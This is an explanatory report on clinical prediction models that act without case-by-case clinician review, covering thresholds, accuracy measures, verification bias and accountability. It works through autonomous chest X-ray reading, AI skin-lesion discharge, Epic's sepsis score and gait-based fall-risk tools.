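# Accountability and oversight for clinical prediction models used without case-by-case review

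## What does it mean to use a prediction that no clinician checks?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses data about a person to estimate the chance that they have or will develop a health condition. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. One is a conventional regression equation that estimates the risk of a permanent stoma, a surgical opening for waste, after an operation for a blocked colon. The other is a neural network that checks heart tracings with a normal rhythm for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

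Doctors have used clinical prediction models for decades, weighing each prediction alongside everything else they know about the patient before making a decision. This is per-case review, in which a qualified clinician checks each output and can change it before it affects the patient. Some models are now used without this review. Software reads chest X-rays in places that have no radiologist. Companies also sell gait tools, which estimate the risk of a fall or injury from the way a person moves, to buyers who may employ no clinician.

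### From a photograph to a decision

A person with diabetes, for example, may have a photograph taken of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Software turns the image into a score for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. The score alone does not determine what happens next, so someone has to choose a threshold. Patients who score above it get a referral or a specialist's second look, and the rest go home.

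Choosing the threshold is a medical judgment about which mistake is worse. Van Calster and colleagues discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between a conservative and a more extensive operation, and guidance often puts the threshold at 10%. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. In general, using a threshold of t means treating the harm of a false alarm as t/(1 − t) times the benefit of a correct flag. Clinicians from different countries agreed on the facts, but the thresholds they considered reasonable for ADNEX ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who reviews each case can depart from the threshold for a patient who is frail or dreads a second operation. Without that review, the judgment of whoever set the threshold applies to every patient.

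The clinician's check normally sits between the score and the action, but it need not cover both sides of the threshold. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, simulated a one-sided version on 6,904 stored photographs that three retina specialists had already graded. Images that the software scored as negative received a final "negative" with no human reading. The specialists' readings counted only for the rest. For diabetic retinopathy this cut the specialists' workload to between 7% and 8% of the images, and the share of diseased images caught fell from 91.7% to 88.4%. For a second condition, a blocked retinal vein, nothing was lost. The software's threshold aimed to catch 99% of diseased images, yet the numbers imply that it screened out about 3.6% of the retinopathy images that the specialists had caught on their own. (The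 study's listed affiliations include VUNO, the company that makes the software.)

### Four ways the check can be missing

A prediction most plainly goes unchecked when the system is designed to work without a clinician. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) defines an autonomous diagnostic system by three conditions: it analyzes a patient's data without needing a clinician's input at the time, it produces an output that people are meant to act on, and no human has to review that output before they do. Its clearest example is software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania. Health programs buy it because radiologists are scarce and the software can work without one. An unreviewed output can also lead to no action. A patient with active tuberculosis whose X-ray scores below the threshold may go home untreated and infect others.

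The check can also disappear without anyone choosing to automate a decision. A ward protocol may tell nurses to take certain steps whenever a risk score passes some value, and over time nobody asks whether the score fits the patient. More often, the unchecked predictions are for patients whose scores fall below the alert threshold. A hospital can truthfully report that a clinician reads every alert, even though no clinician reviews the predictions for these patients. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of European data protection law, uses the term "partial automation" for systems that make decisions themselves and ask for human input only in certain cases.

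In nominal review, a clinician signs off each output but lacks the time, information or authority to judge it. The best-documented case comes from the US insurer Cigna. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, through a system that let them sign denials without opening the patient's file. The system, called PxDx, compares diagnoses with a list of accepted tests and procedures. It is not a clinical prediction model, and Cigna says that it does not use AI to review claims, as Healthcare Dive reported. The case still shows that a doctor's signature on each decision does not guarantee that a doctor has judged it.

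*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for effective human oversight: the power to change what happens (causal power), knowledge of when and how to step in (epistemic access), the ability to carry out the action (self-control), and the wish to prevent the harm (fitting intentions). A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case without opening the file may have causal power but cannot have epistemic access. UK data protection law is similar. Under the Information Commissioner's Office guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, a decision with no "meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says the regulator expects a reviewer to have real authority, understand the basis for the output, and be able to override it. Inside Privacy adds that designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement,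 because that work comes before any actual decision. Even a reviewer who meets all these tests may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it.

Finally, there may be no clinician involved at all. Brown and Yamoah describe chatbots in Ghana that collect symptoms by mobile phone and tell people whether to seek care. For some users, the chatbot may be the main form of triage. There is also no clinician when a gait app rates a runner's injury risk, or when a sports team or employer runs a movement screen on its own people. The runner, coach or manager who acts on the score isn't trained to notice when it looks wrong.

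### A scale of autonomy, and its gaps

Several groups have tried to grade medical AI by how much it does alone. The scale with the most practical weight in the United States is probably AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, from the American Medical Association, which maintains the procedure codes that American doctors use for billing. The panel in charge of the codes revised it in May 2026. It sorts software into three categories:

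- **Assistive** software picks out clinically relevant data and leaves the interpretation to a physician.
- **Augmentative** software produces a new quantity or category, such as an index or a risk score, but draws no conclusion from it.
- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion on its own. At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a physician must accept or reject. At Level II it gives a reasonable opportunity to stop an impending action, for instance through an alert. At Level III it starts the action itself, which continues unless a physician intervenes.

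The panel has accepted 43 codes classified this way, up from one in 2021, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. But the scale arose from a billing problem. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* explains that the categories describe the machine's work relative to the physician's. They do not measure danger, and they correspond poorly to the four gaps above.

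A fall-risk score is augmentative on this scale because the software outputs only a score. If a hospital then adopts a protocol that assigns or withholds a bedside attendant based on the score, without anyone reviewing the decision, it is using augmentative software autonomously, even though the software hasn't changed. The scale also fits unflagged cases poorly. Level II relies on a chance to stop an impending action, but when the model misses a patient, there is no action to stop. Level I requires a physician's judgment but sets no minimum for the time or information behind it, so a nominal review could satisfy it. Tools sold directly to runners or employers are not billed under a physician's code at all.

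A single autonomy label also leaves out the stakes. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* points out that two tools at the same level of autonomy can differ greatly in their impact, so it grades autonomy and impact separately. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with robots in care, asks for four separate descriptions, one covering who sets the goals, who can override the system and who remains accountable. Four descriptions are clumsier than a single label, but they would catch the hospital protocol just described.

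### How to measure accuracy

A threshold divides people into four groups. True positives (TP) have the outcome and are flagged, while false negatives (FN) have the outcome but are not flagged. False positives (FP) are flagged but do not have the outcome, and true negatives (TN) neither have the outcome nor are flagged. Most of the usual measures are ratios of these counts. The last column below gives results for ADNEX, from data that Van Calster and colleagues report on 894 women whose data were not used to build the model. The first three figures use the 10% threshold.

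| Measure | Meaning | Formula | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the outcome whom the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the outcome whom the model does not flag | TN / (TN + FP) | 64% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged people who have the outcome | TP / (TP + FP) | 72% |
| AUC | Chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it | P(score with outcome > score without) | 0.91 |
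| Calibration | Agreement between estimated chances and actual frequencies | Among people with estimate x, share with the outcome = x | 23% more cancers than predicted |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a model is right among patients who have the condition and among those who don't, but nobody knows which group a patient belongs to when the model makes its prediction. PPV is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, so it is the measure that applies to a patient who has just been flagged. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. Nearly half the women in the ADNEX group had a malignant tumor. In a group where only 5% did, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 12%, meaning roughly seven in eight flags would be false.

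The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if someone divided every ADNEX estimate by 100, the AUC would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for extensive surgery. Checking calibration would expose the fault. A surgeon might well notice a run of absurdly low estimates, but a protocol that only compares each estimate with a threshold would not detect the error. Van Calster and colleagues also argue that no AUC is high enough to make a model useful by itself, because usefulness depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

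Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep strong discrimination (which the AUC measures) or calibration after its release and still harm patients. In the self-fulfilling prophecies they describe, a model predicts that a patient will do badly, doctors withhold treatment for that reason, and the patient then does badly, which makes the prediction look correct.

### Why missed cases stay hidden

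A false alarm usually leads to another test, which comes back clear, and somebody learns that the model was wrong. A missed case prompts no further test, and the disease may surface a year later in another clinic, where no one has reason to connect it with the old score.

Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an imaginary screening program of 500 people. The scan looks abnormal in 100 people, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have cancer. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 are found to have cancer. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the same cancer rates hold for the people in each group who had no biopsy, there are about 67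 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, nearly all of the latter undetected. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

Whether the test looks good or poor after this correction depends on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%. A screening program finds few of these cancers because it seldom examines people with normal results.

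Deliberate sampling can reveal some missed errors. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* describes a chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease and a second automated step that sorts its conversations by quality. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of 100 of the 1,803 conversations rated "good" and found four with critical safety problems, including one in which the chatbot misidentified a drug as a different one.

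Flagged cases can also mislead. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that acting on a high-risk score may prevent the event that would have shown the score to be right. If a patient with a high fall-risk score gets an attendant and never falls, the record does not show whether the flag was a false alarm or the attendant prevented a fall.

### Who has to answer for the result

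Five parties are usually involved. The developer builds the model and, if it is a regulated device, is responsible for it as the manufacturer. The deployer uses the model and may be a hospital, insurer, employer, sports team or armed service. The clinician, if there is one, treats the patient. The regulator decides which models may be sold and for what purposes. The patient lives with the consequences, and may be an employee or athlete who never thought of the screening as medicine.

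Suppose that the software misses disease in a patient's retina and the patient loses sight. Accountability means having to explain to the patient why the threshold was set where it was, and having to fix the problem for the next patient. Oversight means being able to notice the misses accumulating and switch the software off. Liability means having to pay for the harm. One organization may have all three duties, but often they fall to different organizations, or nobody has one of them.

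Oversight does not require a person to review every decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as monitoring a system and intervening when needed, and separates three layers. Real-time oversight, which includes per-case review, corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight tracks performance across many cases and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. A model used without per-case review has lost most of the first layer and relies on the other two. Older terms for the human role are "human-in-the-loop", for a person who takes part in the decisions, and "human-on-the-loop", for one who monitors from outside and intervenes when something looks wrong.

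Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use an existing term for a person in that position, the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. Nominal review creates this role almost automatically, because the reviewer's signature can be used to assign blame.

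When a clinician confirms or rejects each output, most legal experts hold that clinician responsible for the decision, Brown and Yamoah write in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. Without the clinician, they argue, accountability becomes unclear. In the Tanzanian tuberculosis programs, they write, patients are not told that software has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human reading. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (Abramoff, Tobey and Char, 2020) addresses accountability by defining autonomous AI as AI that decides without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. Abramoff founded Digital Diagnostics, which develops such systems. The definition is not law, and it covers only the duty to pay. A company that has promised to pay for missed cases may still never learn of them, because the deployer holds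 any records of the patients and their later diagnoses, and those records may not exist.

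## How are unchecked predictions used in care today?

A clinic in Lithuania uses software that signs off normal chest X-rays, and hospitals in England use another program to discharge patients whose moles look harmless. In both cases no specialist has to see the image. The use of unchecked predictions is less obvious in American hospitals, where a model from Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic patient records, scores patients for sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts a clinician only when the score is high.

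### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

The Lithuanian company Oxipit launched its chest X-ray program, ChestLink, in 2022. According to Sectra's *Oxipit*, it was the first product with European certification for autonomous chest X-ray analysis (a CE mark in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class for medical devices). Sectra, a Swedish medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 and now offers the program through its marketplace.

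Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* describes a program that analyzes chest X-rays of adults. If the program finds nothing abnormal, it issues and signs the report, and no radiologist reads the image. All other X-rays go to the radiologists' worklist in order of priority, with suspected findings marked. Oxipit begins an installation by running the program on the clinic's past X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many normal ones it could clear with high certainty. Sectra recommends the fully autonomous mode for departments that already use a semi-autonomous one.

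AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes an installation at Kaunas City Polyclinic, which performs 110,000 chest exams a year. The clinic uses ChestLink in preventive checkups for employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. Most are presumably healthy, and those with clear X-rays can go home soon after the exam.

Two evaluations indicate how cautious the program is. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* describes a test by Louis Plesner of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues on X-rays from 1,529 patients. The program could have removed up to 28% of the normal X-rays from the radiologists' work, and Plesner said the team found no image on which it had made a major mistake. In a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays from primary care, Oxipit (2022) reported a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. Nearly every abnormal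 X-ray would have gone to a radiologist, but so would almost two-thirds of the normal ones. The specificity is low because the program clears an image only when it is highly certain. Both teams worked from collections of images, so neither could measure what happens to patients sent home after an automated report.

The saving is also smaller than these percentages suggest, because they apply only to normal X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British comparison of ChestLink with 82,761 reports by clinicians, in which about 45% of the X-rays were normal. If the program cleared 28% to 36% of those, 13% to 16% of all X-rays would bypass the radiologist. Oxipit advertises a range of 15% to 40% of daily reporting. Reaching 40% would require a higher specificity than either the Danish or the Finnish study found, even if every X-ray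 were normal.

### Moles without a dermatologist

DERM, from the London company Skin Analytics, has a similar role to ChestLink but assesses skin instead of lungs, and a much larger share of its use is on people who already have a suspicious symptom. In England, a family doctor who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway. Staff photograph the mole or other lesion using a smartphone with a magnifying lens and upload the image to DERM, which returns a suspected diagnosis. If the diagnosis is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case and decides what to do. If it is benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the pathway with the result and advice to seek help if the lesion keeps changing. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes this sequence and adds that hospitals may use DERM either alone or with a "second read" by a health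 professional.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service on which technologies to use, recommended DERM in May 2025 for three years while researchers collect more evidence. Its committee had at first recommended only more research. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that all 18 NHS trusts (organizations that run hospitals or other services) in the South East region would start using DERM that autumn, in a three-year program covering 9 million people. Another 25 trusts already used it. Skin Analytics, the company behind DERM, says it has detected over 25,000 cancers among the more than 250,000 people it has checked. In June 2026, the company announced DERM Zero, a version certified for autonomous assessments from a standard smartphone (Skin Analytics,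 2026).

In the company's own monitoring, DERM had a sensitivity of about 98% and a negative predictive value of 99.5%, meaning that 99.5% of people with a benign result did not have cancer. The second figure is high partly because only 6% of referred patients have cancer, according to NIHR ARC KSS, a health research collaboration in south-east England. A hospital that discharged every patient without examining them would be right 94% of the time. DERM reduces the chance that a discharged patient has cancer from about 1 in 17 to 1 in 200.

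That is a large reduction, but more than 650,000 people entered the urgent pathway in 2023/24, and NHS England thinks DERM could discharge around 30% of cases. If the whole country used DERM at that rate, and 1 in 200 discharged patients had cancer, it would send home nearly 1,000 people with undiagnosed skin cancer each year.

Dermatologists also miss cancers, so DERM should be judged against them. A 2024 report by the consultancy Edge Health, written for an NHS England program, found that dermatologists who ruled out melanoma face to face were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for DERM at a similar rate of disease. The review covered more than 33,500 NHS patients, according to *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics’ DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024). This is good evidence that DERM is at least competitive, though melanoma is only one kind of skin cancer. NHS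 England says only that DERM "may" detect cancer about as accurately as a dermatologist. Verification bias may also inflate DERM's figures, since patients who go home with a benign result normally have no biopsy.

NHS England's conditions retain some human review. Hospitals should get informed consent before using DERM. They should also consider a second read when they first introduce it, and move to autonomous use once they are confident in how it works locally. Patients with black or brown skin should have a second read throughout the three years. Performance in these groups looks similar so far, but they account for few cases. Only 0.5% of British skin cancers occur in Black and Asian patients, according to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*. The company's platform can automatically send patients with the two darkest skin types to a clinician when DERM would otherwise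 discharge them, which affects 2% to 4% of patients.

### A sepsis score in the background

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic's model is meant to help hospitals start treatment sooner. It uses data that staff have already entered in the patient's record, such as age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and medications, to calculate a score from 0 to 100. The hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it can trigger an alert, after which a clinician may examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics. A score below the threshold triggers nothing, and the model calculates a new score 15 minutes later.

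Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018 and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the best-known external validation, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Most seriously for a warning system, only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not treated promptly by clinicians.

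Much of the gap between 0.83 and 0.63 comes from how each side defined a successful prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns partly to predict what doctors already suspect. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded any score that came after a clinician had acted. Singh criticized Epic for choosing a definition that matters less to patients, but did not say its analysis was wrong.

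Later studies showed that the model's poor performance at Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 patients at 11 sites, and found an AUC of 0.65. One study contributed nine of those sites, where AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, well above the rate elsewhere. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, where good warnings would have been most useful.

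The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses a different kind of model and lets each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it across 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. It performed better than the first version at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, and this time the results broadly agreed with Epic's figures.

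In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) then ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. The AUC across 198,494 encounters was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

| Version | Who measured it | AUC |
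|---|---|---|
| First | Epic, three sites | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | The 2021 Michigan study, one health system | 0.63 |
| First | Patel and colleagues, 11 sites pooled | 0.65 |
| First | Wong, Currey and colleagues, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Epic, three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second | Wong, Currey and colleagues, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
| Second | Dutta and colleagues, one health system | 0.85–0.94 |

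The second version is clearly better, but these AUCs slightly overstate its performance. In the Boston study, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below someone who is seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under the definition of sepsis that Epic had used to build the model. It also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at the four sites.

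False alarms remain common too. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that uses another hospital's threshold could miss more cases or flag more patients than it intended. Neither study tested whether using the model saves lives.

Hospitals have been slow to switch. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the first. When the pooled results came out in 2026, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that most of the underlying studies had tested first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). That is a fair defense of the new model, but it doesn't help patients in hospitals that were still using the old one.

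### Who looks at the low scores?

In all three systems, clinicians review the patients the software flags, while the others get no review on the basis of their score. The share of patients who go unflagged varies widely. ChestLink would clear perhaps one X-ray in seven in a general hospital, and DERM might discharge three patients in ten. The results from the four health systems imply that 81% to 95% of patients never triggered the sepsis model's alert at the 60% setting. Of these patients, 97% to 99% did not develop sepsis, but the group was so large that it still included about 3,000 of the 7,401 sepsis cases.

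But the consequences of missing a case differ between systems. A sepsis score is an extra chance to catch the illness, because if the score is low, a nurse may still notice a fever and a doctor may still order antibiotics. When DERM discharges a patient, the software's reading replaces the specialist's, and the next chance depends on the patient noticing that the mole has changed. The same is true of a driver in Kaunas whose chest X-ray the software reads as normal, except that a driver without symptoms may have nothing to notice.

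A single count of "AI-assisted decisions" can mislead. The sepsis model makes far more unreviewed predictions than DERM, but its errors usually leave ordinary care in place, while an error by DERM can remove the specialist appointment that the family doctor requested.

### Predictions that don't look medical

Hospitals also use models for work that they consider administrative. In *Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings*, Fihn, Saria and colleagues (2022) list billing, staffing, patient flow, scheduling and insurance preapprovals among the likely uses, and suggest that such tasks usually carry less risk than clinical decisions. That seems right for a model that orders supplies, but it is less obvious for one that affects who gets an appointment.

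Epic sells a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. A clinic can use the score to send an extra reminder, which does little harm if the prediction is wrong. It can also book a second patient into the same slot. If both patients arrive, one has to wait or both get a shorter visit. This is most likely to happen to people who have missed appointments before, whatever the reason. Epic reports an AUC of 0.77 for the model. Patel and colleagues found only two external studies of it, with a pooled AUC of 0.62. The larger study, of 92,457 outpatients, found an AUC of 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

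A doctor is unlikely to review these scores one by one, because booking is not usually considered a medical decision. US device law also largely excludes administrative software. Patients, however, tend to be less comfortable with predictions about missed appointments or unpaid bills than with predictions about sepsis or stroke. The boundary between administrative and medical predictions is even harder to defend when insurers predict how long a patient will need care, because those predictions can affect when payment stops.

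### Why the check goes

Care providers usually drop the check because they lack the staff to do it. Skin Analytics' *The world's most advanced AI skin cancer pathways* reports that one in four consultant dermatologist posts is unfilled. In 2023/24, 120,000 people on England's urgent skin cancer pathway waited more than 28 days to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out. HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* (2022) gives a similar reason for Oxipit's launch, attributing the move to autonomy to understaffed radiology departments rather than to the technology itself.

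The sepsis model produces too many predictions for clinicians to check them all. The typical patient at the University of Michigan received 93 scores during the newer study. Even at ten seconds each, checking them would take a clinician more than 15 minutes per patient, and nearly all of that time would be spent on patients without sepsis.

Saving money and time is another reason to leave predictions unchecked. According to Philpott, the 2024 report on DERM estimated that the NHS gets back £2.30 for each £1 it spends, or £86 per case. For the South East rollout, Skin Analytics expects to free 13,500 hours of consultants' time a year, equal to about 27,000 appointments. The company assumes that hospitals could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment, though elsewhere in the same announcement it says up to 40%. Almost all of this saving comes from patients whom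 no dermatologist sees. A second read of every benign result would remove much of it, so hospitals have a strong reason to end second reads after the early period, whether or not they have learned much from them.

The argument from shortages is serious because waiting harms patients. A patient with cancer who waits two months behind people with harmless moles is also a missed case, at least for those two months. Press releases often pair the claim that there is a shortage with the claim that the software is accurate enough to replace the old system, but a shortage shows only that the old system is failing.

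Some hospital leaders expect human review to end in routine treatment as well as triage. In MedCity News' *NYU Langone Health*, Devin Mann and Paul Testa, who lead health informatics at that New York hospital system, predict fully autonomous clinical AI within about five years. NYU already has an AI assistant for patients who measure their blood pressure at home, but a human is still involved in adjusting doses. Mann expects no human to be involved in five years, and Testa sees "no reason" to keep one. Getting a patient's blood pressure to its target can take six to nine months, mostly because each small change in medication needs another contact with the clinic. Mann and Testa make a similar case for diabetic retinopathy screening. Mann also argues that AI would not replace anyone in some work, because health systems will never hire the 50,000 dietitians that good care would require.

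Blood pressure is a favorable example, though. A cuff measures it, guidelines specify how to respond to the reading, and the next reading shows fairly soon whether the change in dose worked. Sepsis has none of these advantages. The same model had three different accuracies under three accepted definitions of sepsis, and once a doctor has given antibiotics, it can be hard to know what would have happened without them.

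## How well do gait-based tools predict injury?

Gait partly predicts which older people will fall. In pooled research, wearable sensors identified a little over half of the people who went on to fall. Commercial screens that score injury risk in young adults, mostly from jumps and squats, have done little better than guessing. Many of these tools give their results directly to the user or a coach, with no clinician to question them.

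### From a footstep to a risk band

Gait tools use several kinds of sensors. The motion sensors in a phone can register each step from a pocket. Researchers often strap a similar device, called an inertial measurement unit, to the waist or lower back to record acceleration and rotation. Smart insoles measure pressure under the foot, force plates measure how hard a person pushes against the ground, and camera systems track the joints on video.

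Software then divides the recording into steps and calculates features from them. Walking speed and step length are the simplest. Double support time is the share of the walking cycle in which both feet touch the ground. It is usually between 20% and 40% and tends to be lower in people with good balance. Asymmetry is the difference between left and right steps, which often grows after an injury to one leg. Variability is how much one step differs from the next.

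A model combines the features into a score. The model may be a regression formula or a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees. The developer chooses thresholds that divide the scores into bands, such as low and high risk, and attaches advice to each band.

The meaning of a risk band depends on what the developer trained the model to recognize, which isn't always a fall. Ghoreishi, Ansah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Importance of Stopping Elderly Accidents, Deaths, and Injuries*, trained a random forest on recordings from insoles with eight pressure sensors each. It sorted 24 older adults into high and low fall risk with about 88% accuracy. But the risk labels came from two clinical tests, and the researchers kept only the people for whom both tests gave the same result, which removed 23 of 47. One test times a person getting up from a chair, walking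 three meters, returning and sitting down. Everyone left in the low-risk group took less than 13 seconds and everyone in the high-risk group took more than 20, so this time alone could have separated the groups. Only 5 of the 14 people in the high-risk group had fallen in the previous year.

The study tested whether gait features alone are enough. The model that used only the usual gait features was 71% accurate, and the highest-ranked feature overall was how long the foot stays flat on the ground, a sign of cautious walking. With 24 people, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. A buyer could not tell from an accuracy figure of 88% how many falls the insoles could predict.

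### Walking Steadiness on the iPhone

Walking Steadiness, a free iPhone feature, uses sensor data to advise users without involving a clinician. Apple (2021) announced it in June 2021 and contrasted it with the usual assessment of fall risk, in which a care provider asks questions and examines the person. The phone records walking from a pocket or near the waist. An algorithm uses speed, step length, double support time and asymmetry to classify the user's steadiness as OK, Low or Very Low. Users can choose to be notified when the result is Low or Very Low, and the app then directs them to strength and balance exercises.

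According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, the notification means that the user's steadiness is low enough to raise their risk of falling in the next 12 months. The user may be the only person who ever sees this health prediction. Apple's *Measure health with motion*, a session for software developers, presents the feature as a way for other companies' apps to interpret a person's risk of falling.

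Apple's launch statement includes no figure for how often the bands are right. Apple says the feature draws on data from more than 100,000 participants in the Apple Heart and Movement Study, which it calls the largest data set ever used to study fall risk. A large data set can help a developer build a good model, but its size doesn't show that the model works well.

Apple's report on its health features, *Empowering people to live a healthier day* (2022, updated 2023), refers to "extensive clinical validation" of its mobility features and directs readers to a technical paper for details. The May 2021 edition of that paper, Apple's *Measuring Walking Quality Through iPhone Mobility Metrics*, tests how well the phone measures walking. Older adults carried two iPhones across an eight-meter pressure mat, and Apple compared the phones' readings with the mat's. Apple designed the measurements on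 359 people and checked them on another 179, with an average age of about 75.

On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, walking speed scored 0.92, step length 0.84 and double support time only 0.53. The phone's errors in double support time had a standard deviation of 2.95 percentage points. At a normal walking pace, double support time varied between participants by a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so the error was nearly as large as the differences the phone was supposed to detect. Apple found too few people with uneven steps to test the asymmetry measure, so it asked younger adults to wear a locked knee brace. The paper acknowledges that a brace may not reproduce the uneven walk of someone with a neurological disease.

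The paper also cites research linking a drop in walking speed of 10 centimeters per second within a year to a risk of falls in older people. In Apple's validation group, the smallest change the phone could reliably detect was 14 centimeters per second for the typical participant. Averaging over months of everyday walks may well make smaller changes detectable, but the mat test can't show how much smaller.

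None of this tests the prediction itself. To test it, Apple would have to record each user's band, wait a year, and count the falls in each band. The launch statement, the mobility sections of the health report and the 2021 paper don't report such a count. These documents therefore provide much stronger evidence that the phone can measure speed and step length than that it can predict falls over the next 12 months.

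Apple's descriptions also leave the regulatory status of Walking Steadiness unclear. The health report says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared AFib History, which tracks an irregular heartbeat, but doesn't say this about Walking Steadiness. The user guide states that iPhones "aren't medical devices", but this doesn't settle the question, because Apple products also run features that the FDA has cleared. Apple most likely treats Walking Steadiness as a wellness feature, a category that can fall outside device regulation.

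### How many falls would a sensor catch?

The best available estimate for wearables in general comes from *Accuracy of wearable devices in predicting falls in older adults* (Mou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 20 studies of 3,569 older adults and found a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.89. Most of the sensors were research devices worn on the trunk, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of Walking Steadiness or any other product.

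About a quarter of older adults fall each year. At these rates, if 1,000 older people wore such a sensor and 300 of them were going to fall, it would flag 165 of the 300 (55%) and miss 135. It would also raise 77 false alarms among the 700 who would not fall (11%). In a fitter group of 1,000, where only 100 were going to fall, it would flag 55, miss 45 and raise 99 false alarms.

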